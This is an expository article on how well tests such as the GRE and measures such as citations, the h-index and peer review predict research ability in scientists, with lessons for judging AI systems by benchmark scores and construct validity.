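# Predictors of research ability in human scientists and lessons for measuring AI

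## What it means for a test to predict research ability

Research ability is the capacity to find out things that nobody knew before. People who train, hire or fund scientists have long wanted to recognise it before there is any research to judge. Psychologists have tried to predict it with reasoning tests, personality questionnaires and teachers' opinions. Scientometricians, who study science through counts of papers and citations, have used early publication records. People who want to know whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do research now face the same problem, because they often have only its scores on narrower skills.

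Every year, doctoral programmes have to choose between applicants whose doctoral research does not exist yet. *Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions* (Woo, LeBreton and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical decision might run. The committee first ranks all applicants on numbers, such as undergraduate grades and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test of verbal and quantitative reasoning. It then reads the personal statements, CVs and letters of recommendation of the top quarter or half, perhaps interviews a shortlist, and settles the offers in discussion. Similarly, the evaluator of an AI system may have scores from component tests, each of which measures a single skill used in research, such as coding or choosing between hypotheses. From these scores, the evaluator wants to infer whether the system could take a project from a question to a result.

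### Predictors, criteria and correlation

A predictor is a measure, such as a test score, used to forecast later performance. The criterion is the measure of success being forecast. Woo and colleagues point out that what universities call their "admission criteria" are actually predictors. The criteria are graduate grades, completed degrees, dissertations and publications.

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores are related. To calculate it, researchers express each person's two scores as distances above or below the group average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), multiply the two distances, and average the products across the group. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. When one measure is a predictor and the other its criterion, psychologists call r the validity coefficient.

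The coefficient can also be used to forecast an applicant's score on the criterion. If a test has a validity of 0.3, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above average on it has an expected criterion score 0.6 standard deviations above average. The square of r is the variance explained, which is the share of the criterion's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that goes with differences in the predictor. At r = 0.3 that share is 9%, and the other 91% comes from everything else, including measurement error.

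Neither number is easy to picture. To illustrate the difference validity makes, Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, made up data for groups of 1,000 people, each with a test score and a performance score between 0 and 50. Any performance score above 25 counted as a success. With a validity of 0.52, 79% of people in the highest band of test scores succeeded, compared with 14% in the lowest band. With a validity of 0.19, the figures were 67% and 41%.

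Two more of Allred's data sets share a coefficient of 0.65 but have different patterns. In one, high scorers on the test all perform well, while low scorers' performance varies widely. In the other, low scorers' performance is easy to predict, while high scorers' performance varies widely. A programme with few places would much prefer the first test, but it can't tell from the coefficient alone which one it has.

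### One applicant and a whole intake

Suppose that both measures follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Someone in the top half on the predictor then has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of being in the top half on the criterion. That is about 56% at r = 0.2 and 67% at r = 0.5, where a coin toss would give 50%.

The formula follows from geometry. In standard units, the criterion can be written as r times the predictor plus √(1 − r²) times an independent error. If the predictor is plotted against the error, the population forms a cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the centre. The people who are above average on both predictor and criterion fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing that angle by 2π gives their share of the population, and doubling the result gives their share of the top half on the predictor.

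Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, calculated that at r = 0.25, a person in the top third on the predictor has a 43.6% chance of landing in the top third on the outcome and a 23.6% chance of landing in the bottom third, compared with 33.3% for each by random guess. At r = 0.50, the chances are 54.9% and 14%. A middling score carries almost no information, since at r = 0.25 people in the middle third on the predictor land in the middle third on the outcome only 34.3% of the time. Gardner and Neufeld, in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, found that forecasts for the middle 80% of people improve relatively little as the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Correlations much above 0.30 are rare in psychology, as Mõttus notes, so it is usually a mistake to infer from a high score that someone will probably perform at a high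 level.

A weak test can still be useful. In the 1930s it was common to judge a test by its "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the test's validity. This is the fraction by which the test shrinks the typical error of a forecast. A validity of 0.20 shrinks the error by 2%, and a validity of 0.50 shrinks it by 13%. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought this index made people too pessimistic about tests. An employer needs many of the people hired to turn out well, not an accurate forecast for each applicant. How many turn out well depends on the test's validity, the proportion who would turn out well without any test, and the selection ratio, which is the proportion of applicants the employer hires.

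The table shows some of the results that Taylor and Russell worked out for normally distributed measures, with the variance explained alongside.

| Validity (r) | Variance explained | Successes among those chosen: half of applicants would succeed, best half chosen | Half would succeed, best tenth chosen | One in twenty would succeed, best twentieth chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
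| 0.10 | 1% | 53% | 57% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% | 64% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 71% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% | 84% | 24% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% | 95% | 39% |

A modest test helps more when an employer selects a smaller share of applicants. An employer who uses a test with a validity of 0.50 and hires only the top fifth of applicants does slightly better than one who has a perfect test but must hire 65% of them. A modest test can help this much because errors in predicting individuals largely cancel across a group. Any one person hired may disappoint, but the top scorers from a large pool will on average outperform a group chosen at random.

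The last column comes closest to the goal of many research programmes, which is to find the rare outstanding scientist. Suppose 500 people apply for 25 places, and 25 of the applicants would go on to do outstanding work. On average, a lottery would admit 1.25 of those 25, while a test with a validity of 0.20 would admit between two and three, more than twice as many, but still turn away about 22. A dean who wants a better intake therefore has good reason to use such a test, even though it probably shows very little about any particular rejected applicant.

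These figures hold only if the coefficient applies to the people one is choosing among. Taylor and Russell assumed that applicants resemble the present employees on whom the test was tried out. Admissions research often has data only on students whom a programme has already admitted, and their narrower spread of scores (range restriction) distorts the coefficient. Someone evaluating a single AI system has a different problem. Errors cannot cancel out across many cases, so the evaluator is in much the same position as someone judging one applicant.

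### Reliability and attenuation

A low coefficient can mean that the predictor has little to do with research, or that one of the two measures is noisy. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that would reappear if one repeated the measurement. *Graduate Record Exam (GRE)* (Newsom, 2025) reports reliabilities of 0.91 for the quantitative section, 0.82 for the verbal and 0.78 for analytical writing, based on people who took the test twice. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of one minus the reliability. For the verbal section, this is about 0.42 standard deviations, so two applicants half a standard deviation apart could easily change places if they took the test again.

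Random error always pulls a correlation towards zero on average. It widens the spread of the scores, and since it is as often positive as negative it adds nothing to the average product from which r comes. Psychologists call the effect attenuation, and its size is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of criterion)

Suppose the true correlation between an ability and research success is 0.5. If a test measures the ability perfectly but the criterion (the measure of research success) has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, and the variance explained will fall by half, from 25% to 12.5%. Even a test that predicted true success perfectly would correlate with this criterion at no more than about 0.71.

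One can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate what it would have been without error, as *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* explains. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. In *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910), he recalled that some eminent authorities had at first declared it mathematically wrong. By 1910 his critics had moved to a stronger objection, that the formula holds for truly accidental errors but the discrepancies between successive psychological measurements are often not accidental. This objection still applies. If the professor who wrote an applicant's letter of recommendation later grades her thesis, his liking for her affects both measures, and the observed correlation may be too high even before correction.

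The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliability assumed for the criterion. An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.28 if the criterion's reliability is 0.5, and 0.40 if it is 0.25. Assuming that the usual measures of scientific success are mostly noise can therefore make a weak predictor look respectable, so that assumption needs its own evidence. An admissions committee has to use the test with its errors, so the fair correction for its purposes is for error in the criterion alone. Correcting for error in both measures addresses the more theoretical question of how strongly the underlying ability correlates with the underlying success.

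### What a further predictor adds

Committees seldom rely on a single measure, so the value of adding another depends on the ones they already use. Incremental validity is how much a predictor improves a forecast already based on other predictors. Suppose two tests each have a validity of 0.3. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the best weighted combination has a validity of 0.42. If they correlate at 0.8, the combination reaches only 0.32, so the second test takes up an afternoon of every applicant's time and barely improves the forecast.

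Newsom reports, from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, that the GRE's verbal and quantitative sections together correlate at 0.46 with a combined measure of graduate grades and performance. Adding the GRE subject test, which covers the applicant's own field, raises the correlation to 0.52 and the variance explained from 21% to 27%. This gain is useful, but much smaller than one would expect from the subject test alone. The same caution applies to an AI system with many component scores, because ten scores that rise and fall together contain little more information than one.

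### Whether the test measures what it names

Everything so far concerns criterion-related validity, the evidence that scores on a predictor correlate with scores on a criterion. Construct validity, by contrast, is the extent to which a test's scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure, an attribute such as reasoning or creativity that nobody can observe directly. In Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's classic 1955 statement, construct validation is involved whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes this statement in a critique of AI testing. Strictly speaking, as Woo and colleagues stress, validity is a property of the inferences people draw from a test's scores, not of the test itself. The same GRE score might support a forecast of first-year grades but not one about research.

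A test can predict success without measuring the ability in question, and the reverse is also possible. A vocabulary test might predict success in a doctorate because it reflects years of good schooling, which would make it useful even though it doesn't measure scientific talent. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work in which high scores on medical examination questions did not predict how well AI models handled real clinical records. The questions may well have measured medical knowledge, but that knowledge was evidently not enough to handle the records.

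Construct validity matters a great deal for benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which developers compare AI models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that users and policymakers care about the capability behind a score, and much less about how a system does on one particular mathematics benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe how a score can fail to reflect capability. Some benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model that knows the answer may lose marks over the layout. Others reuse exams that are taken without a calculator and use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on them is a poor guide to how a model copes with larger numbers.

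Their review covered 445 benchmarks for language models. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, while fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless. The counts don't support a conclusion that strong, because a benchmark without published evidence of validity may still measure what it is meant to measure. But anyone who draws an inference from a benchmark score has the burden of showing that the inference is valid.

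Bean and colleagues also found that 61% of the benchmarks tested composite abilities, which are made up of several narrower ones, and they recommend measuring the parts separately. Research ability is surely a composite. Separate scores make it easier to see where a system or a student is weak, but they don't show how the parts combine. Only a comparison with whole pieces of research can show that. The comparison needs a criterion for good research, such as a count of publications, and this is also an indirect measure, just as a GRE score is an indirect measure of research ability.

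## What counts as success in research

The fullest measure of success in research would be everything a person ever adds to knowledge, including how others use it decades later. The psychologist Robert Thorndike called this kind of complete, final goal the ultimate criterion. Nobody can observe it, so studies of scientists rely on substitutes such as finished doctorates, papers, citations, prizes and the opinions of colleagues. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good substitute the criterion problem.

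By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had published hundreds of studies of how well tests predict job performance. According to Gottfredson (1991), these studies began to show that researchers took much more care over the tests than over the measures of success. Bechtoldt (1951) noted that when selection happens in stages, the measure of success at one stage (the criterion) may become a predictor for the next. For example, a doctorate is the criterion for an admissions test and later a predictor for a hiring committee.

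### Deficiency and contamination

In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists insisted on validating tests but had done little systematic study of how to construct criteria. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts four kinds of bias from their work. A criterion can leave out something important (criterion deficiency), include something irrelevant (criterion contamination), treat unequal units as equal (a first paper may mean more than a fortieth), or give the wrong weights to measures combined into one score.

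Contamination can be random error or systematic bias, as *Evaluating Criterion* explains. Random error weakens correlations, but systematic bias can raise or lower them. Suppose that citation counts depend equally on a scientist's contribution and on the prestige of her department, and that contribution and prestige are unrelated. A test that correlates at 0.2 with contribution and at 0.4 with prestige will correlate at 0.42 with citations, about twice its correlation with contribution. If the same test had no relation to prestige, it would correlate with citations at only 0.14.

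A deficient measure of success, one that omits part of what matters, can make a good test look useless. Suppose originality and output count equally towards a scientist's contribution and are uncorrelated, but a study measures only output. A test that correlates 0.5 with originality and zero with output has a validity of 0.35 for contribution, but the study will find a validity of zero.

### The usual substitutes

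Completing a doctorate is the simplest criterion, and it is available within a few years. But it does not reflect the quality of the thesis, since a brilliant one and a barely adequate one both earn the degree. Suppose some quality follows a bell curve among students, and the top half finish while the rest drop out. Even a perfect measure of that quality would correlate with completion at only 0.80. If the top 90% finish, the correlation would be only 0.58.

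Money, illness and supervision also affect who finishes. Belavy, Owen and Livingston (2020), in *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?*, found that students with experienced, research-intensive supervisors in their university's priority areas published more, were cited more and dropped out less. Better students may have ended up with those supervisors. But if the research environment did help, completion and publication agree partly because both reflect that environment as well as the student's ability.

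Paper counts make finer distinctions, but they give a minor note the same weight as a major discovery and miss much of what scholars publish in books. They also inflate the output of people who collaborate, because each author of a ten-author paper usually gets credit for a whole paper. Dividing the credit by ten removes this inflation, but it gives the person who had the idea the same share as someone who ran one routine analysis.

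Citations come closer to measuring influence, although many are only passing mentions. In *Quantifying Scholarly Impact*, Antonakis and Lalive used published data on articles in two management journals to compare a ranking by all citations with a ranking by only those citations that were central to the citing article. The two rankings correlated at 0.71 for one journal and 0.66 for the other. Citation rates also differ widely between fields. In figures they collected, recent articles in cell biology gathered citations at 7.5 times the rate of those in finance.

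The h-index, which Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines counts of papers and citations. A scientist has an h-index of 13 if 13 of her papers have at least 13 citations each. Antonakis and Lalive found that it correlated at 0.91 with total citations across 80 scholars, so it may add little to a plain citation count. But their sample ran from assistant professors with almost no citations to Nobel laureates with tens of thousands, and a range that wide raises the correlation.

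The h-index gives almost no extra credit for a very influential paper. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Hans Eysenck had similar h-indexes, 52 and 50, but the papers counted in Kahneman's had 24,450 citations and those counted in Eysenck's had 6,812. The index also can't fall, even if a scientist stops working. Co-authorship inflates it, and one correction for this that Antonakis and Lalive cite cut the average h-index of a group of physicists from 19 to about 9.

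Prizes mark work that experts consider outstanding, but they leave out nearly everyone. If the best scientist in every thousand wins a prize, even a perfect measure of merit will correlate with winning at only 0.11. Prize winners can also have low publication and citation counts. Finn Kydland, a Nobel laureate in economics, had 21 indexed papers and an h-index of 10. Antonakis and Lalive picked 15 fellows of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology at random, and 12 of them had a higher h-index than Kydland. Winning may also bring extra citations, which could explain some of the correlation between prizes and citations.

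Expert ratings can reflect things that no count includes, but a scientist's fame may influence them, and experts disagree. Antonakis and Lalive asked nine psychologists to rank ten eminent psychologists, and eight economists to rank ten Nobel laureates in economics. The average rankings had a reliability of 0.81 in psychology and 0.70 in economics. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single expert's ranking would have a reliability of only about 0.32 in psychology and 0.23 in economics.

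The table shows how closely four counts agreed with the experts' average ranking. Antonakis and Lalive reported the figures for the h-index, and the other figures can be calculated from the data they published.

| Count | Rank correlation with experts, ten psychologists | Rank correlation with experts, ten economists |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Total citations | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Citations per paper | 0.74 | 0.37 |
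| h-index | 0.09 | 0.77 |

With only ten people in a group, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily arise by chance. Only two of the eight correlations are higher than that, and they are for different counts. Everyone on the lists was already eminent, which probably lowers the correlations. Still, a researcher who chose the h-index because it matched expert opinion in economics would not have found the same match in psychology.

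### Two psychologists in two different orders

Two of the ten psychologists were Eysenck, who studied personality, and Solomon Asch, known for his experiments on conformity. In April 2007 Eysenck had 1,230 indexed papers, 39,246 citations and an h-index of 50, while Asch had 23 papers, 5,586 citations and an h-index of 14. But Asch averaged 243 citations per paper, compared with 32 for Eysenck. The experts also ranked Asch higher, with an average rank of 5.0 compared with 6.7 for Eysenck.

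Suppose both men had taken a test of research talent as students, and Asch had scored higher. The test would look wrong about this pair in a study that measured success by paper counts, but right in one that used expert rankings.

If the measures are combined into one ranking, the order depends on the weight each measure gets. Among the ten psychologists, Eysenck ranks first for papers and tenth for citations per paper, while Asch ranks tenth for papers and fourth for citations per paper. With equal weights, Eysenck is ahead, with an average rank of 5.5 to Asch's 7. If citations per paper count double, Asch is ahead, with an average of 6 to Eysenck's 7.

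### Two committees and the same papers

Judgments of single papers are easier to check than judgments of careers, because two groups can assess the same paper independently. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has run this experiment twice. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

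The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, while committees accepting at random would have disagreed on 35%. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and counting near misses as agreement lowered the rate to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

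The committees agreed least about the best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, with only three in common. This makes such honours an unreliable way to identify outstanding researchers. In a related survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed about a third of the time.

The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. These correlations estimate the reliability of a committee's score for one paper. After adjusting the 2014 scores for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the remaining variance reflected a quality that all reviewers saw and half was particular to the reviewer. But if that were right, averages of three reviews should have correlated at about 0.75, because averaging cuts the reviewer-specific variance to a third.

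Discussion among reviewers may explain the gap. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, notes that reviewers' scores converge as they talk, so a statistical model can wrongly attribute agreement within one committee to the quality of the paper. In 2021, discussion raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586. Huang also used public reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would disagree 20–25% of the time, with no clear trend. The model behind this figure somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

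Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree and still be wrong, for example if both accepted papers by their number of references. They therefore compared the reviewers' 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The first figure probably understates how well reviewers' scores predict citations, because the committees had accepted papers largely by score, which narrowed the range of scores. But one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

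Good and bad luck largely cancel out for someone who submits thirty papers, but not for a doctoral student who submits two. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging young researchers by their papers at top conferences.

### Departmental prestige and the Matthew effect

Scientists in prestigious departments publish more. These departments may hire better scientists, or they may make scientists more productive, in which case paper counts partly measure the employer. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, using data on 2,453 computer scientists at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

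Researchers first paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had doctorates from departments of different prestige. The person with the more prestigious doctorate published no more papers in the first five years of the job but received about 300 more citations. They then paired people who had similar training and similar records before being hired. The person with the more prestigious job published 5.1 more papers and received 344 more citations on average over five years. The median difference in citations was smaller, at 112, and the person in the more prestigious department published more in only 57% of pairs.

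Way and colleagues found only weak evidence that prestigious departments hire or keep the most productive people. New hires at departments ranked ten places higher in prestige had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they were hired, and prestigious departments lost staff at about the same rate as others. But matching can't rule out that hiring committees spotted something else, such as unusually strong letters of recommendation.

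One plausible reason researchers at prestigious institutions produce more is that they have more help. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues on 78,000 faculty members in 25 disciplines, including pairs in which one researcher moved to a place with more available labour and the other to a place with less. Zhang and colleagues found that funded labour, which allowed larger research groups, explained the link between prestige and output. However, *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* describes the evidence on prestigious departments as divided.

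A prestigious job isn't a clean measure of success either. *Take me where I want to go* cites a study of more than 200 male biochemists in which the prestige of their doctoral universities predicted the prestige of their later employers, but their earlier output did not. Large gaps in hiring don't by themselves prove unfairness, though, because a very high bar can turn small differences in merit into large differences in hiring, as *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows. If one university's students are on average half a standard deviation better than another's, and only people at least three standard deviations above the weaker university's average get jobs, the stronger university's students will get them 4.6 times as often.

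Recognition tends to go to those who already have it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "Matthew effect" after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. For example, readers may credit a famous coauthor with most of the work on a joint paper. Fame also affects what gets published. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* cites evidence that a prestigious affiliation helps a paper more when reviewers can see the authors' names.

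Early luck can therefore last. Shott (2022), in *Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy*, found that archaeologists on the faculty of doctoral and master's programmes had similar output around the time they were hired, but that a gap opened later in their careers. Shott attributes the gap to cumulative advantage, in which early success brings the means for further success. If a lucky first job raises a scientist's citations every year, her citation counts will look very reliable, and correcting for random error won't remove the luck.

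Working at an elite institution may still have only a modest effect on a researcher's record. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports that researchers at elite institutions published 8.5% more papers than others in their first 15 years and received 62% more citations. These gaps were 0.11 and 0.38 standard deviations. Even the larger one corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.19 between elite affiliation and citations, or under 4% of the variance. If a test correlated at 0.4 with getting into an elite institution and had no other link with citations, its validity for predicting citations would be about 0.07, which is small but could account for most of a reported validity of 0.1.

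### Whether the criterion is to blame

When a test predicts research success poorly, its defenders can always say that success was measured badly. For ordinary jobs, they have some evidence for this. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend tests of general mental ability, meaning whatever is common to performance on many different cognitive tests. In older data they reanalysed, these tests had an average validity of 0.49 for hands-on performance, where employees do parts of the job under observation, and 0.27 for supervisors' ratings.

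Both figures are already corrected for random error in the criterion, so that error shouldn't explain the gap. Cucina and Hayes argue that ratings leave out job knowledge and reflect social factors. But a hands-on exercise is also a test, which may explain part of its agreement with ability tests. Supervisors may also notice important things that a short exercise misses, such as whether someone finishes what they start. Research differs from these jobs because it has no standard exercise that amounts to making a discovery.

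If a test's true correlation with research success were 0.5, random error in the criterion could lower the observed correlation to 0.1 only if the criterion's reliability were just 0.04. For an observed correlation of 0.2, the reliability would have to be 0.16. The criteria described above are more reliable than this. Committee scores for a single paper reach 0.55 to 0.59, and even a single expert's ranking of eminent colleagues reaches 0.23 to 0.32. With a reliability of 0.55, correcting for random error raises an observed correlation of 0.1 only to 0.13. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to explain a very weak correlation, although it could roughly halve a test's correlation with a single expert's opinion.

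Deficiency and systematic bias are harder to rule out, because a criterion can have both and still be repeatable. Anyone who recounts Eysenck's papers will get about the same number. The best check is to keep the same test and improve the criterion. Suppose a group's test scores correlate at 0.1 with citations. Researchers could adjust the citations for field and co-authors, compare scientists in similar departments, and have several experts read the papers without the authors' names. If the criterion was at fault, the correlation should rise as the criterion improves. If it stays near 0.1, the test is probably weak, unless the group was too narrowly selected to show a correlation.

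Comparing the test with another predictor on the same people also helps. If their early papers correlate with later citations at 0.5 and their test scores at only 0.1, then citations are fairly predictable and the test fails to capture much of what can be predicted. But a scientist may owe both her early papers and her later citations to the same well-funded laboratory. The comparison is more convincing for people who changed departments in between.

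## Admissions tests and research during the doctorate

The Carnegie Foundation and four American universities created the GRE in the 1930s to measure what students had learned in college. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) took it over in 1948 and still runs it. The current general test has three sections (Kurysheva, Dilaver and colleagues, 2024, *To Test or Not to Test?*). The verbal section tests how well people understand and analyse the kind of text they will meet in graduate school. The quantitative section covers basic mathematics and reasoning with numbers. The analytical writing section, which replaced a section of reasoning problems in 2002, covers critical thinking and written argument. Separate subject tests measure knowledge of a single field, such as physics or psychology.

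Many American science programmes have recently stopped requiring the test, and the number taken each year fell from about 585,000 in 2015–16 to about 342,000 in 2021–22. Much of the argument over dropping it is about whether it predicts research or only coursework.

### The older American studies

Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, pooled 6,589 correlations from 1,753 separate groups of students, covering 82,659 people. For each pairing of a test with an outcome, they averaged the correlations, giving larger groups more weight. Enrolled students' scores had only about three-quarters of the spread of applicants' scores, so the researchers raised the averages to estimate the correlations among all applicants. When the outcome was grades or faculty ratings, they also raised the averages to correct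 for random error in the grades and ratings, but not in the test scores.

The table gives their corrected correlations, with the uncorrected averages in brackets.

| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject test | Undergraduate grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year graduate grades | 0.34 (0.24) | 0.38 (0.24) | 0.45 (0.34) | 0.33 (0.30) |
| Overall graduate grades | 0.34 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.41 (0.31) | 0.30 (0.28) |
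| Comprehensive exams | 0.44 (0.34) | 0.26 (0.19) | 0.51 (0.43) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.42 (0.23) | 0.47 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.30) | 0.35 (0.25) |
| Completing the degree | 0.18 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.32) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Research output | 0.09 (0.07) | 0.11 (0.08) | 0.21 (0.17) | no figure |
| Citations | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.23 (0.17) | 0.24 (0.20) | no figure |

Research output here includes whether a student had published, how many papers she had published and how many conference papers she had given. The quantitative score explains about 14% of the variance in first-year grades but only 1.2% of the variance in research output. Subject tests predict every outcome in the table better, but they still explain only 4.4% of the variance in research output.

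Some of the contrast between faculty ratings and research output comes from the corrections. Kuncel and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.52 for ratings, which helped to raise the quantitative section's correlation with them from 0.25 to 0.47. They had no reliability figure for research output, so the correlation with output rose only from 0.08 to 0.11. Still, the uncorrected correlation with ratings is about three times the one with output. They also did not correct undergraduate grades for their narrowed range, so it is fairer to compare grades and test scores using the uncorrected figures. By that comparison, undergraduate grades predict graduate grades slightly better than either general section does.

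The evidence on research is also older than the evidence on grades and covers far fewer students, about 3,300 for research output compared with about 45,000 for first-year grades. Most of the data on output, and all of the data on citations, came from a single 1966 study by Creager of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. The validities for output also seemed to vary between settings. Kuncel and colleagues estimated that 90% of them lay between −0.04 and 0.26 for the quantitative section and between 0.01 and 0.41 for subject tests.

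Kuncel and colleagues had expected subject tests to be the best predictors. Research on ordinary jobs suggests that general ability helps people mainly by letting them learn the job, and that job knowledge is more closely related to performance than general ability is. A student who already knows a lot of chemistry can fit new findings into what she knows, and may do useful work sooner. A high subject score may also reflect interest in the field, which the general test would largely miss.

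### Why most of the later results were nonsignificant

Feldon and colleagues (2023) reached a much harsher verdict in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, concluding that the GRE had no predictive value in most comparisons. They collected 1,659 effects (correlations and similar results) from 201 studies dated between 1957 and 2022. Of the effects, 62.3% were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large more than 5% of the time. The average correlation was 0.18, which means that GRE scores explained 3.24% of the variance in outcomes.

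But a nonsignificant result in a small study doesn't show that the validity is zero. The median sample had 105 students, and at that size an observed correlation must reach about 0.19 to be significant. If every study had 105 students and the true correlation were always 0.18, about 55% of the results would be nonsignificant. If the true correlation were 0.10, about 83% would be. A study would need roughly 780 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

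The direction of the results is more informative than the number of significant ones. Of the 1,659 effects, 1,376 were positive and 278 were negative, whereas about half should have been negative if the GRE predicted nothing. Many of the effects came from the same studies, so they are not independent, but an imbalance that large would be very unlikely if the true validity were zero everywhere.

Feldon and colleagues also compared their finding that the GRE explained 4% of the variance in overall graduate grades with the 11.6% implied by the 2001 meta-analysis. Most of the gap arises because the 11.6% comes from corrected correlations and the 4% from uncorrected ones. The uncorrected correlations in the meta-analysis imply about 5%. Feldon and colleagues suggested instead that the test had become less valid as the student population became more diverse.

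The correlation may still have declined somewhat. In a model that Feldon and colleagues fitted to all outcomes, the average correlation fell from 0.22 in 1957 to 0.15 in 2022. But their data give little support to the diversity explanation, because the share of students from racial minorities made no detectable difference to the correlation, though few studies reported that share. Kuncel and colleagues had earlier found no trend over time in the correlations with first-year grades.

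More than half of the effects behind the 3.24% concerned grades, so it is not an estimate for research. The analysis also covered only the general test, leaving out the subject tests that had predicted research best. The journal has since published a correction to the article, so anyone reusing its exact figures should check them against the correction.

### Biomedical students at Vanderbilt

In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) collected data on 683 students who entered Vanderbilt University's biomedical doctoral programme between 2003 and 2011, and analysed the 495 with complete admissions data. To isolate what the GRE added, they controlled for undergraduate grades, college selectivity, earlier advanced degrees, minority and international status, gender and year of entry.

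The scores did predict grades in coursework. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar students, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative section had first-semester grades 0.16 standard deviations higher. The difference was also 0.16 for students with verbal scores one standard deviation higher, and 0.28 for those with undergraduate grades one standard deviation higher. For average grades over the first two years, the verbal figure fell to 0.11 and the quantitative figure was no longer statistically significant.

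None of the three scores predicted who would pass the qualifying exam, graduate, finish sooner, give more conference presentations, win a grant or fellowship, or publish more first-author papers. The 271 graduates with publication data averaged 1.8 first-author papers, and the number of papers was unrelated to their quantitative scores even before any adjustment.

Supervisors also rated 210 of the graduates on ten qualities. Students with higher verbal scores got better ratings for handling classwork, and slightly better ones for writing and keeping up with the literature. Students with higher writing scores got better ratings for leadership. No GRE score predicted ratings for drive, creativity in designing experiments, technical ability or overall productivity as a scientist. Three scores and ten ratings make 30 possible relationships, so one or two of the four found could easily be due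 to chance. The link between verbal scores and classwork is the strongest of the four and the least likely to be a chance result.

Moneta-Koehler and colleagues concluded that GRE scores can't help committees select people with research skills, but their sample of 271 students is too small to establish that. A correlation in a group of that size has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so their result is compatible with the uncorrected correlations of 0.07 and 0.08 in the 2001 meta-analysis. In both studies, the general test predicted very little about research output, so their results roughly agree on this point, even though the studies can look contradictory.

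Bridgeman, who works for ETS, and Cline defend the test in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022). They point out that no Vanderbilt student with three or more papers scored below 550 on the quantitative section, and that half of these students scored at least 700. But the average for all the Vanderbilt students was 693, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about 2% scored below 550. The most productive students therefore had about the same scores as everyone else.

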